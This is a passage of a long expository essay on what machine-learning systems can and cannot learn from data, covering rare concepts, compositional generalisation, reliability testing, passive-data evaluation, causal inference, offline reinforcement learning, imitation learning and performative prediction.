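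Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence for models trained on web data in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images and tested 34 models, including versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency went with roughly the same gain in performance, even after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. At this rate, a concept with 100 pictures would need 10,000 to achieve two of these gains, and getting them from a bigger web crawl would require one 100 times as large.

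Later work has weakened the link between frequency and performance. In 2024, larger models were already narrowing the gap on rare concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a CLIP-style model trained with rare concepts shown more often. It beat a comparison model on those concepts with half as many training samples, and did only negligibly worse on common ones. Performance on some frequent concepts was still poor, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. Repeating existing images also can't help with concepts that have no images in the data.

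Language models have changed more, but in small ones, how often a fact appears in the training data still matters a great deal. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small open model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 training documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. The relationship is inconsistent, though. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that had occurred at most ten times and forgot others that had occurred more than a thousand times.

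Much of the difficulty for large models is now in retrieving facts rather than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, and also checked whether the model could answer ordinary questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. Letting the model reason before it answered added 20 percentage points for the least-visited pages and 11 for the most-visited.

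Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact on a seldom-visited Wikipedia page is still fairly prominent. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on more specialised material that persist even as models get larger.

For some facts, the error rate also has a minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the Good-Turing argument to birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the next birthday drawn from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of not being in the data at all. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model trained on this text should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training. Further training can teach it to say that it doesn't know, but can't supply the date. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery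 Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a learner has to observe, from systematic facts, which a learner can work out from rules.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Many rare cases are combinations of things that are each more common. Suppose a car meets a loose horse on one trip in 10,000 and thick fog on one trip in 100. If the two are unrelated, it meets a horse in fog on one trip in a million. In 100,000 trips, it will meet about ten horses and drive through fog about a thousand times, but there is a 90% chance that it will never meet a horse in fog. If the car can work out what to do from what it has learned about horses and about fog, it needs no examples of the combination. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Feldman's argument assumes that a learner can't handle a group until it has seen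 a member of it, and that assumption doesn't hold for a learner with this ability.

Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but if a model represents a red cube as a quantity for "red" plus a quantity for "cube", then in principle 19 well-chosen combinations determine the other 81. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that a few combinations are enough for perfect generalisation when a model has this additive structure. In the paper's experiments, models developed the structure when they saw more different combinations, but not when they only saw more data. CLIP and DINO, another widely used vision model, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, so they probably have the structure only in part.

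Memorising and combining can also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a model whose answer is a weighted sum of the features present in a case, where feature frequencies follow a power law. It proves that when the answers contain no noise, training recovers the right weight for nearly every feature in the data, including many that appear only once. The error then falls at least as fast as $n^{-(1-1/a)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the rate at which the missing mass falls. The guarantee also covers test cases that combine rare features that never appeared together in training.

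They then trained neural networks to add up three images. Most were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each with an assigned value, that appeared exactly once in the training data. The test cases contained two of these characters together. Networks that read each image separately and combined the results had a test loss, a measure of error, of 0.14 to 0.18. Their loss rose to between 0.6 and 2.9 when a strong penalty stopped them from memorising. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. The test reused the same ten character images, so it did not measure whether the networks could recognise a new drawing of one. It also helped the successful networks that their designers had already split the task into its three parts.

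In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple shapes, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. Models that saw many combinations of properties with few images of each did better than models that saw few combinations with many images of each. The models had much more trouble when a single property fell outside the range they were trained on. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they drew in-between sizes correctly 97% of the time and coped with radii up to 24, but failed from 27 onwards. After training on images of two to seven objects, they were right only about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine. Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference outside the training range.

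Two models with the same data and design can also behave differently on the same unfamiliar case. In ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, four models learned to rotate an arrow to every angle outside the training range, and three failed badly at the angles farthest from it. The models were small and the pictures artificial, but eight ready-made image generators also had trouble. None followed a requested size, and the best got the number of objects right 58% of the time.

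Some things don't combine in a regular way. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Knowing what "before" looks like in one case is little help in the other. The horse in fog falls between these two examples. A model could learn from other objects how fog makes the horse harder to see, but fog also shortens the time left to brake, and the car has to combine that with how a frightened horse moves.

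### Proving that failures are rare

A car that copes with a horse in fog without ever having met one saves its makers a long search for examples. They still have to show that the car rarely fails, and this takes a different calculation. If a car fails with probability $p$ per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without failing is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$. This equals 5% when

$$pn = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

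If a car drives $n$ miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $3/n$ per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of driving that far without a failure would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It doesn't depend on how the car works or what data it learned from.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for deaths on American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance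 that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious outcomes are much easier to test because they are more common. To show that it was no worse than human drivers on reported injuries, the car would need 3.9 million miles without one, which the fleet could drive in two months.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one contributor asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20% would take 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already a product in use, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the inference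 assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, then, the count of miles has to start again after a software update or a move to a city with different traffic.

The problem is older than self-driving cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered it for systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system may be required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

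Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six rounds of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

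The other shortcut is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the programmers may make the same mistakes, and ruling that out would take about as many hours of testing as the test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

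## What can records of past behaviour not show, however many there are?

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic assumes that the test miles are a fair sample of the miles the car will drive later. Much of the data behind today's AI systems is passive data, which people and machines record as a by-product of other activities, and it isn't a fair sample of anything in particular. A film service has ratings for the films its customers chose to watch, and a hospital has results for the treatments its doctors chose to give. These records can grow without limit and still leave out what customers would have thought of the films they skipped, or how patients would have done on another treatment.

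Maximilian Nickel, a researcher at Meta, turned this worry into a theorem in *No Free Delivery Service* (2024). Nickel asks whether anyone can know from passive data how well a model performs, which is a question about testing rather than training. On Nickel's account, a model could be excellent and its owners might still have no valid way to find out.

### Different tastes, identical ratings

Nickel's argument uses two distributions. The sampling distribution $S$ describes how likely each case is to be recorded, so it is the training distribution when nobody controls the collection. The target distribution $T$ describes how much each case counts in judging the model. For a film service, a case is a user paired with a film. $S$ gives most of its weight to popular films and films that people expected to like. In Nickel's analysis, $T$ gives every possible pair the same weight.

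Testing is easy for anyone who can draw cases at random from $T$. If each error lies between 0 and 1, the average error on $m$ random cases is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points. The formula holds for any model, and the number of users and films doesn't appear in it. But the ratings that a film service already has come from $S$, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

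Nickel pictures the ratings as a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and mostly empty cells. A possible world is a way of filling in the whole table that agrees with every recorded rating. If anything at all could go in the empty cells, the recorded ratings would be no guide to them, so Nickel assumes that tastes are fairly simple. In a table of rank $k$ or less, $k$ numbers for each user and $k$ for each film are enough to work out every rating:

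$$r = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \cdots + a_k b_k.$$

The $a$'s describe the user and the $b$'s describe the film. For instance, $a_1$ could be how much the user enjoys car chases and $b_1$ how many the film has.

With rank 1, three ratings can determine a fourth. If Anna gives one film 2 stars and another 4, and Ben gives the first film 1 star, then Ben must give the second film 2. With rank 2, one rating from Ben isn't enough to determine his other rating. Suppose other people's ratings have already fixed the first film's numbers at 1 and 1 and the second film's at 1 and 0, and Ben gives the first film 4 stars. Ben's numbers could be 4 and 0, or 1 and 3, so he might give the second film 4 stars or 1.

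In general, fixing a user's $k$ numbers takes at least $k$ ratings, as does fixing a film's. The ratings also have to connect the user to films whose own numbers are fixed. We can find the users and films that qualify by removing all those with fewer than $k$ ratings, recounting, and repeating until no more drop out. At $k = 10$, a user with 12 ratings drops out if three of the films they rated are removed for having too few ratings, leaving only nine. Graph theorists call the remaining users and films the $k$-core.

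Nickel's central lemma concerns tables in which some user or film falls outside the $k$-core. Let $L$ be a model's true average error under $T$, and let $\theta$ be any estimate of it that someone computes from the records. If the true table is equally likely to be any of the consistent tables of rank $k$ or less, then for every margin $\varepsilon$,

$$P(|\theta - L| \le \varepsilon) = 0.$$

The proof relies on there being more unknowns than equations. If a user has too few ratings, the table can change in at least one direction without affecting any recorded rating. The tables consistent with the ratings for which the estimate would be about right form a region. If there are $d$ free directions, this region takes up $1/r^d$ of a region $r$ times as wide, and this share shrinks to zero as $r$ grows. Reweighting the ratings to correct for popularity doesn't help, because it starts from the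 same recorded ratings.

The theorem itself adds an assumption about how unevenly people contribute. On many platforms, a few people rate a great deal and most rate little, roughly in line with a power law. If there are $n$ users, the expected number for whom a test can be valid is then at most

$$n\,u(k)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the tail thins out and $u(k)$ changes only slowly. For Book Crossing, a collection of readers' book ratings, Nickel uses a fitted curve on which the share of readers with enough ratings is $(8/k)^{2.38}$. All readers have enough if tastes have rank 8, 58.8% if they have rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20, and 0.2% at rank 100. These percentages come from the curve and not from a count of readers.

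Nickel also ran an experiment on MovieLens 100k, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. He constructed 100 complete tables, each of rank 50 up to a small tolerance, that fitted the recorded ratings almost perfectly. For half of the missing ratings, the two tables that disagreed most were at least 77% of the rating scale apart, or about three stars out of five. The typical disagreement between two tables ranged from 23% to 49% of the scale, depending on the pair. Based on the recorded ratings alone, any of the 100 tables could be the true one, and a model that matched one of them would predict the ratings in many of the others badly.

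### Are all consistent worlds equally likely?

The MovieLens tables show that very different worlds can fit the same ratings, but not that such worlds are likely. Nickel's procedure rewarded each new table for differing from the earlier ones. The tables could differ widely because each had more adjustable numbers than there were ratings. A rank-50 table for 943 users and 1,682 films has 128,750 adjustable numbers, while a rank-10 table would have about 26,000.

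The same experiment also compares groups of users, but one group is too small for the comparison to be strong evidence. At rank 60, 67% of the technicians had enough ratings for a valid test, compared with 14% of the homemakers, but MovieLens 100k has only seven homemakers, so that 14% is one person. Nickel presents the difference as a question of fairness, which is reasonable, since a service can test its model less well on people who rate less.

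The probability of zero in the lemma depends on treating all consistent tables as equally likely. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded set of tables, so Nickel takes the limit of larger and larger regions, and in that limit nearly all the tables contain extremely large numbers. One newcomer with too few ratings can then invalidate the test for a service with a million users, because the newcomer's missing ratings might be billions of stars. But real ratings run from 1 to 5, so a guess of 3 is never off by more than 2, and one newcomer among a million users can hardly change the average error.

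Nickel has a good reason for assuming so little. People use test sets to check a model's assumptions, so it is circular to use a test that is valid only if those assumptions hold. A test on passive data therefore can't confirm an assumption it depends on. Some worlds may still be more plausible than others, however. A psychologist may have separate evidence that people who love nine horror films rarely hate the tenth, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence when filling in the table.

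The uniform target is also open to challenge, because hardly any film service needs to predict what every customer would think of every film. Nickel accepts that valid inferences are possible when $T$ equals $S$, but argues that this isn't the task people have in mind. The right target probably lies somewhere between the uniform one and $S$, since a recommendation is most useful when it leads customers to something they wouldn't have found alone. Nickel extends the theorem to factual questions by treating each possible fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Nearly all such combinations are nonsense, such as "Denmark is the capital of Tuesday", so the uniform target makes less sense there.

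Nickel also argues that collecting more of the same data is hopeless. In his example with 10 million items, a randomly chosen item would take at least $2 \times 10^{21}$ draws to turn up once. That figure seems to come from a mistake. The calculation takes a formula for how many items have a given number of observations and applies it to an item's position in the list. If an item's chance of turning up is proportional to its number of observations, the same power law gives about 12 million draws. Better reasons for pessimism are that new users and films keep arriving without ratings, and that more than 99% of the items in his example have fewer than 100 observations, so filling the gaps by hand would take a huge amount of work.

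Even without the uniform assumptions, if two worlds agree on every recorded case, any test built from those cases gives a model the same score in both, though the model may be good in one and bad in the other. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith's argument from non-ergodicity, this doesn't require the world to change, since tastes in Nickel's model are fixed and free of noise. The best remedy is a random sample from $T$, which can be small. A music service could ask customers to listen to a few randomly chosen songs. It would be harder for a bookseller to persuade people to read randomly chosen novels, and facts can't be sampled randomly because nobody has a list of all the true ones. Where random sampling isn't possible, Nickel suggests collecting the ratings that would bring the most users and items into the core.

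### What records leave open about causes

A hospital that knows the treatment and outcome of every patient it has ever had may still not know whether a treatment works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom reveal about a disease?" is a question about seeing. "Would an aspirin cure my headache?" is about doing, because taking the aspirin is an intervention. "Did the aspirin cure yesterday's headache?" is about imagining, because answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin.

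An invented drug illustrates the gap between seeing and doing. Of 1,000 patients, 290 took the drug and 215 of them (74%) survived. Of the 710 who didn't take it, 227 (32%) survived, so the drug looks very effective.

In fact the drug kills people. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those patients, but any patient without resistance who takes it dies. Nearly all resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug for high blood pressure. So the drug mostly goes to people who were likely to survive anyway. If all 1,000 patients took it, 250 would survive, and if none did, 400 would.

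Now take a rival explanation in which there is no hidden resistance. Patients take the drug or not for reasons that have nothing to do with their chances, and the drug raises anyone's chance of survival from 32% to 74%. Both explanations produce exactly the same records of who took the drug and who survived:

| | Hidden resistance | No hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded survival with the drug | 74% | 74% |
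| Recorded survival without it | 32% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone takes it | 25% | 74% |
| Survival if nobody takes it | 40% | 32% |

A million more patients would make the first two rows more precise and do nothing to choose between the columns.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal. For every causal model there is another that produces the same records but in which some intervention has a different effect. At the next step up, complete knowledge of every intervention still leaves some questions about imagining unanswered, except in special cases that have probability zero if one picks a model at random. They call the whole result the causal hierarchy theorem. They caution that one can still draw causal conclusions from records, but not from records alone.

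A causal assumption can supply what the records lack. Suppose the hospital also recorded blood pressure, and we know that nothing else linked to survival influenced the doctors' choice. Then we can compare treated and untreated patients within each blood pressure group. Among patients with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Among the others, survival was under 2% with the drug and 31% without it. Weighting the two groups by size gives a survival rate of 25% if everyone is treated and 40% if no one is, which are the right answers. But if the doctors also judged by how ill a patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and nothing in the records would reveal the error.

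An experiment makes that assumption unnecessary. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, resistant patients are about equally common in both groups, whatever the doctors might have noticed. The trial needs far fewer patients than the hospital already has on file. With 500 in each group, about 125 would survive with the drug and 200 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even a perfect trial can't always answer questions at the third level, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial's results would be the same either way, so they can't show whether the drug killed a patient who took it and died. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a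 short summary of Pearl's scheme, notes that answering such a question requires at least partial knowledge of the mechanism. A crash investigator can often tell whether a car would have stopped in time if it had braked a second earlier, because the physics of braking is well known.

In advertising, effects estimated from records can be far from those measured in experiments. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion records and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They set aside the control groups and estimated each advert's effect by comparing people who had seen it with similar people who hadn't. In the experiments, the median advert raised page views and similar early steps by 29%, steps such as adding an item to the basket by 18%, and purchases and similar final steps by 5%. The comparisons,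 using the better of two statistical methods, put these increases at 83%, 58% and 24%.

Gordon and colleagues think the fault lies more with the data than with the methods. Facebook uses auctions to choose who sees an advert, partly by predicting who will respond. It doesn't keep the details of each auction, though it could at great expense. Hospital records can be harder to repair, because the hospital's way of working partly hides a patient's true condition. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves, for a model of several hospitals, that the records don't determine how the true condition relates to the outcome.

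*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes systems in which even infinite observation leaves out a great deal about the effects of interventions, and gives this as one reason why learning to predict text need not teach a language model what actions do. But the paper's theorem is about what the data contain, and the text on the internet includes the results of countless trials, as well as explanations of how things work. A model trained on the report of a drug trial has information about the effects of giving people the drug, even though it never gave the drug to anyone. It has less information about the effects of a drug that nobody has tested.

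### Actions that nobody tried

A supermarket that has always sold strawberries at €3 can't learn from its till receipts how many it would sell at €2. Another ten years of receipts at €3 won't help. Engineers face the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to make decisions from logs. The logs record situations, the actions somebody took in them, and the results. From these, the system has to find a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, without trying any actions itself.

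How well the logs cover a policy has an exact definition. Let $d_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ be how often the new policy would find itself in situation $s$ and take action $a$, and let $d_{\text{log}}(s,a)$ be how often that happened under the old policy that produced the logs. The coverage coefficient is the worst ratio between them:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy would cut the price 20% of the time and the old one did so 1% of the time, the ratio for that action is 20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result that, for a limited number of situations, the amount of data that suffices grows in proportion to the best policy's $C$. If the best policy needs an action that never appears in the logs, $C$ is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the old policy.

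Steier (2026) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that this holds only without further assumptions. A shop that has tried €2.50 and €3.50 can make a decent guess about sales at €3 by assuming that they change smoothly with price. That assumption is much less safe for a price of 10 cents, which might attract jam makers who buy in bulk.

Early theory required the logs to cover everything that any policy might do. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later work showed that covering the policy one hopes to learn can be enough. This takes much less data, since a log of good driving needn't include every way of driving off the road. But without knowing the best policy beforehand, nobody can be sure that the logs cover it. Many algorithms therefore use pessimistic estimates for actions with little data, and Steier advises against using a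 learned policy if its estimated coverage is poor.

Coverage also doesn't always make learning practical when there are very many situations. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs problems in which the number of records needed can grow with the square root of the number of situations, even though the records cover the best policy well and the learner has only four candidates for the function that scores each action.

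Without good coverage, a learner can need far more data. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much more with a problem that resembles a combination lock. Such a lock might have ten steps and four buttons. At each step, one button leads to the next step and the other three end the attempt. Somebody who can experiment tries the buttons one at a time, remembers which ones worked, and opens the lock in at most about 40 attempts. If the learner has only a log of attempts in which somebody pressed buttons at random, each attempt has a $1/4^{10}$ chance of opening the lock, so the log needs about a million attempts to contain one success on average. With 20 steps, it would need about a trillion, while the experimenter would need about 80.

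In general, if there are $A$ actions, $S$ situations and $H$ steps, a learner that has to rely on a policy fixed in advance needs a number of attempts that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Xiao and colleagues show that random button-pressing is the best possible choice for the log if nobody knows anything about the lock. They also show that a log from an already good policy doesn't remove the exponential cost of improving on it. Part of the reason is that the good policy may rarely try the alternatives.

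This is a worst case, and Xiao and colleagues say that the problem is manageable if either the number of situations or the number of steps stays small. Most tasks also give more hints than a lock does. For example, a cook can taste the soup halfway through. If the person who produced the log knew the combination, one recorded attempt is enough to open the lock. So the number of records matters less than who made them and what that person was trying to do. But even when a system copies a competent person, small errors can take it into situations that the person never encountered.

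Language models have a version of the same limit. After the initial training on text, developers often improve a model by letting it produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, which works only if some of them are good. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that the model gives to high-quality answers, and shows that such methods need it. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a good answer on each try, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 tries. If the chance is one in a billion, 100 tries will almost certainly produce none. Unlike the shop with its old receipts, though, the model can generate new attempts, so more computing time can sometimes make up for a low chance.

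### A block outside the picture

Copying an expert avoids the problem of untried actions, but it can bring back the hidden cause from the drug example, because the expert may know something that the recording leaves out. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) tested this with a two-armed robot. People produced training examples by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). The task was to pick up a block with the nearer hand and put it somewhere else. The block lay outside the robot's initial field of view.

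The team collected the examples in three ways and used each set to train π0.5, a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence. In the first set, the operators stood in the room, saw the block with their own eyes and reached for it straight away. In the second, they had the same view as the robot's camera but already knew where the block was, and again reached straight away. In the third, they made the robot lean over and look, and chose a hand only once the block was in the picture. Each trained model then had 30 attempts:

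| How the operators worked | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view, already knew the position | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

In the first two sets, the recordings showed the robot choosing the left or right arm for no visible reason. The best a learner can do with such examples is guess, and more of them would only show more exactly that each arm is right half the time. Sharing the robot's view made almost no difference by itself. The operators also had to let the robot see the block before they acted on what they knew. *机器人低质数据泛滥* (彭, 2026), a news report in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, leaves out the middle row, which makes it easy to conclude that sharing the robot's view solved the problem.

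The model chose the right arm in all 30 attempts, but by the rule of three it might still choose wrongly up to 10% of the time. Even so, the gap between 53% and 100% is far too large to be chance. The model also failed to complete the task in 40% of those attempts, so it had other things left to learn. More practice examples may well fix some of those problems, but they wouldn't have fixed the choice of arm, which required the operators to change what they did during the recording.

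## Which data exist only once the system is in use, and can it learn from them then?

If a robot learned from operators who never knocked over a block, it has no example of what to do after knocking one over. Recording more good attempts won't supply one, because the operators don't make the mistakes the robot makes. Data collected before a system starts work also can't show how people will respond to it, or what it should do about things that don't exist yet.

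### Where a copy's mistakes lead

Suppose a system copies an expert and, in the situations the expert gets into, picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a task with $T$ steps. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, that mistake takes the system somewhere the expert never went, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to $T$ wrong actions, a first mistake at step 2 leads to $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most

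$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon(T-1) + \cdots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ and note that on some tasks total error does grow with the square of the task's length. One of their tests was the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a lap takes about 1,000 steering decisions. A program that got one decision in 10,000 wrong would average 0.1 wrong decisions a lap if its mistakes did no further harm. If every decision after its first mistake were also wrong, it would average about 48. On a track a tenth as long it would average about 0.5, so making the track ten times longer leads to nearly a hundred times as many wrong decisions.

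Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing situations by letting the program drive. A person first drives a lap, and the program trains on the recording. Then the program drives and drifts off course, and the person indicates how they would have steered at each point it reached. The program retrains on all the data so far and drives again. A program that trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15.

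In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by copying the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from farther away. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but it used the expert's labels for those moments to learn how to get free. The method helped less in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each guess affects only a small part of what the program sees next, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

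Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a learner that does well in the situations its own decisions lead to. Let $\varepsilon$ be its error rate in those situations, and let $u$ be the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If an expert could always get the kart back on course within ten decisions, one mistake in 10,000 would add at most one wrong decision a lap, compared with 48. If a mistake can't be corrected, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

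DAgger also needs a setting where the policy can make mistakes safely. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real lorry would need a safety driver or a closed course. Ross and colleagues sometimes let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't waste time in situations a better one would avoid. In the Mario test, leaving the expert in control too often slowed learning.

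### When people respond to the prediction

The race track stays the same however the kart drives, but people often change their behaviour because of a prediction. Researchers call this performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. In one of their examples, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In another, a navigation service's forecast of an empty road attracts drivers to it.

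Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel each morning, and 800 take the bridge. An app then starts publishing forecasts of bridge traffic. If it forecasts $x$ drivers, $800 - 0.6x$ take the bridge, because some people avoid a route they expect to be busy. The app is first trained on the old records, so it forecasts 800, and only 320 drivers take the bridge. The developers retrain it on the new count, it forecasts 320, and 608 take the bridge. Further rounds bring 435, 539 and 477 drivers, and the count approaches 500. A forecast of 500 is accurate, because $800 - 0.6 \times 500 = 500$. Ten more years of records from before the app would only have made the developers more confident in 800, because drivers then had no forecast to react to.

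In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will match the outcome it influences if the outcome lies in a fixed range and changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. That line must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

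Retraining can fail to reach that point if people react too strongly to the forecasts. Suppose that when the app forecasts $x$ drivers, for $x$ near 500, $1{,}100 - 1.2x$ drivers take the bridge. A forecast of 550 then brings 440 drivers. If the app next forecasts 440, 572 drivers come, and each later forecast misses by more than the last. The app could fix this by moving its forecast only halfway towards each new count. Starting at 550, it would forecast 495 next and then about 500.

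Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine-learning theory in 2020. In their version of training, the dataset $D$ depends on the model already in use, so each round of retraining solves

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(f_\theta, D(\theta_k)).$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. They proved that, when the error is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum, retraining settles on a stable model if

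$$\frac{s\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $s$ is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ is how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the error rises away from the best settings. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $s\beta/\gamma$. If the traffic app minimises squared error, this factor is 0.6 for the milder drivers and 1.2 for the others.

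A stable model isn't always a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, since the data it produces give no reason to doubt it. They point out that a company can reduce its model's error either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect people, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may come true because savers believe it and withdraw their money.

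Loan applicants have a reason to change the details a model uses to assess them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a simulator, based on real credit data, in which applicants alter their details to look less risky. The alterations are limited in size and don't affect the applicants' chance of repaying. The bank then trains on the altered details. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reports a related experiment and suggests that retraining makes the model rely less on details that applicants can manipulate. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers changes in the data that the model didn't cause. Because of these changes, the stable model, which retraining would otherwise settle on, keeps changing, and retraining has to track it.

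In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same data. That assumption is reasonable for drivers responding to a traffic forecast, but less so for fraudsters. *Performative prediction in a stateful world*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of scams that become more sophisticated in response to filters. If the filter's makers go back to an old version, the scammers still know the tricks they learned from the new one. Retraining can catch a trick once enough examples have arrived, but some people will be scammed before then.

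### A world bigger than the learner

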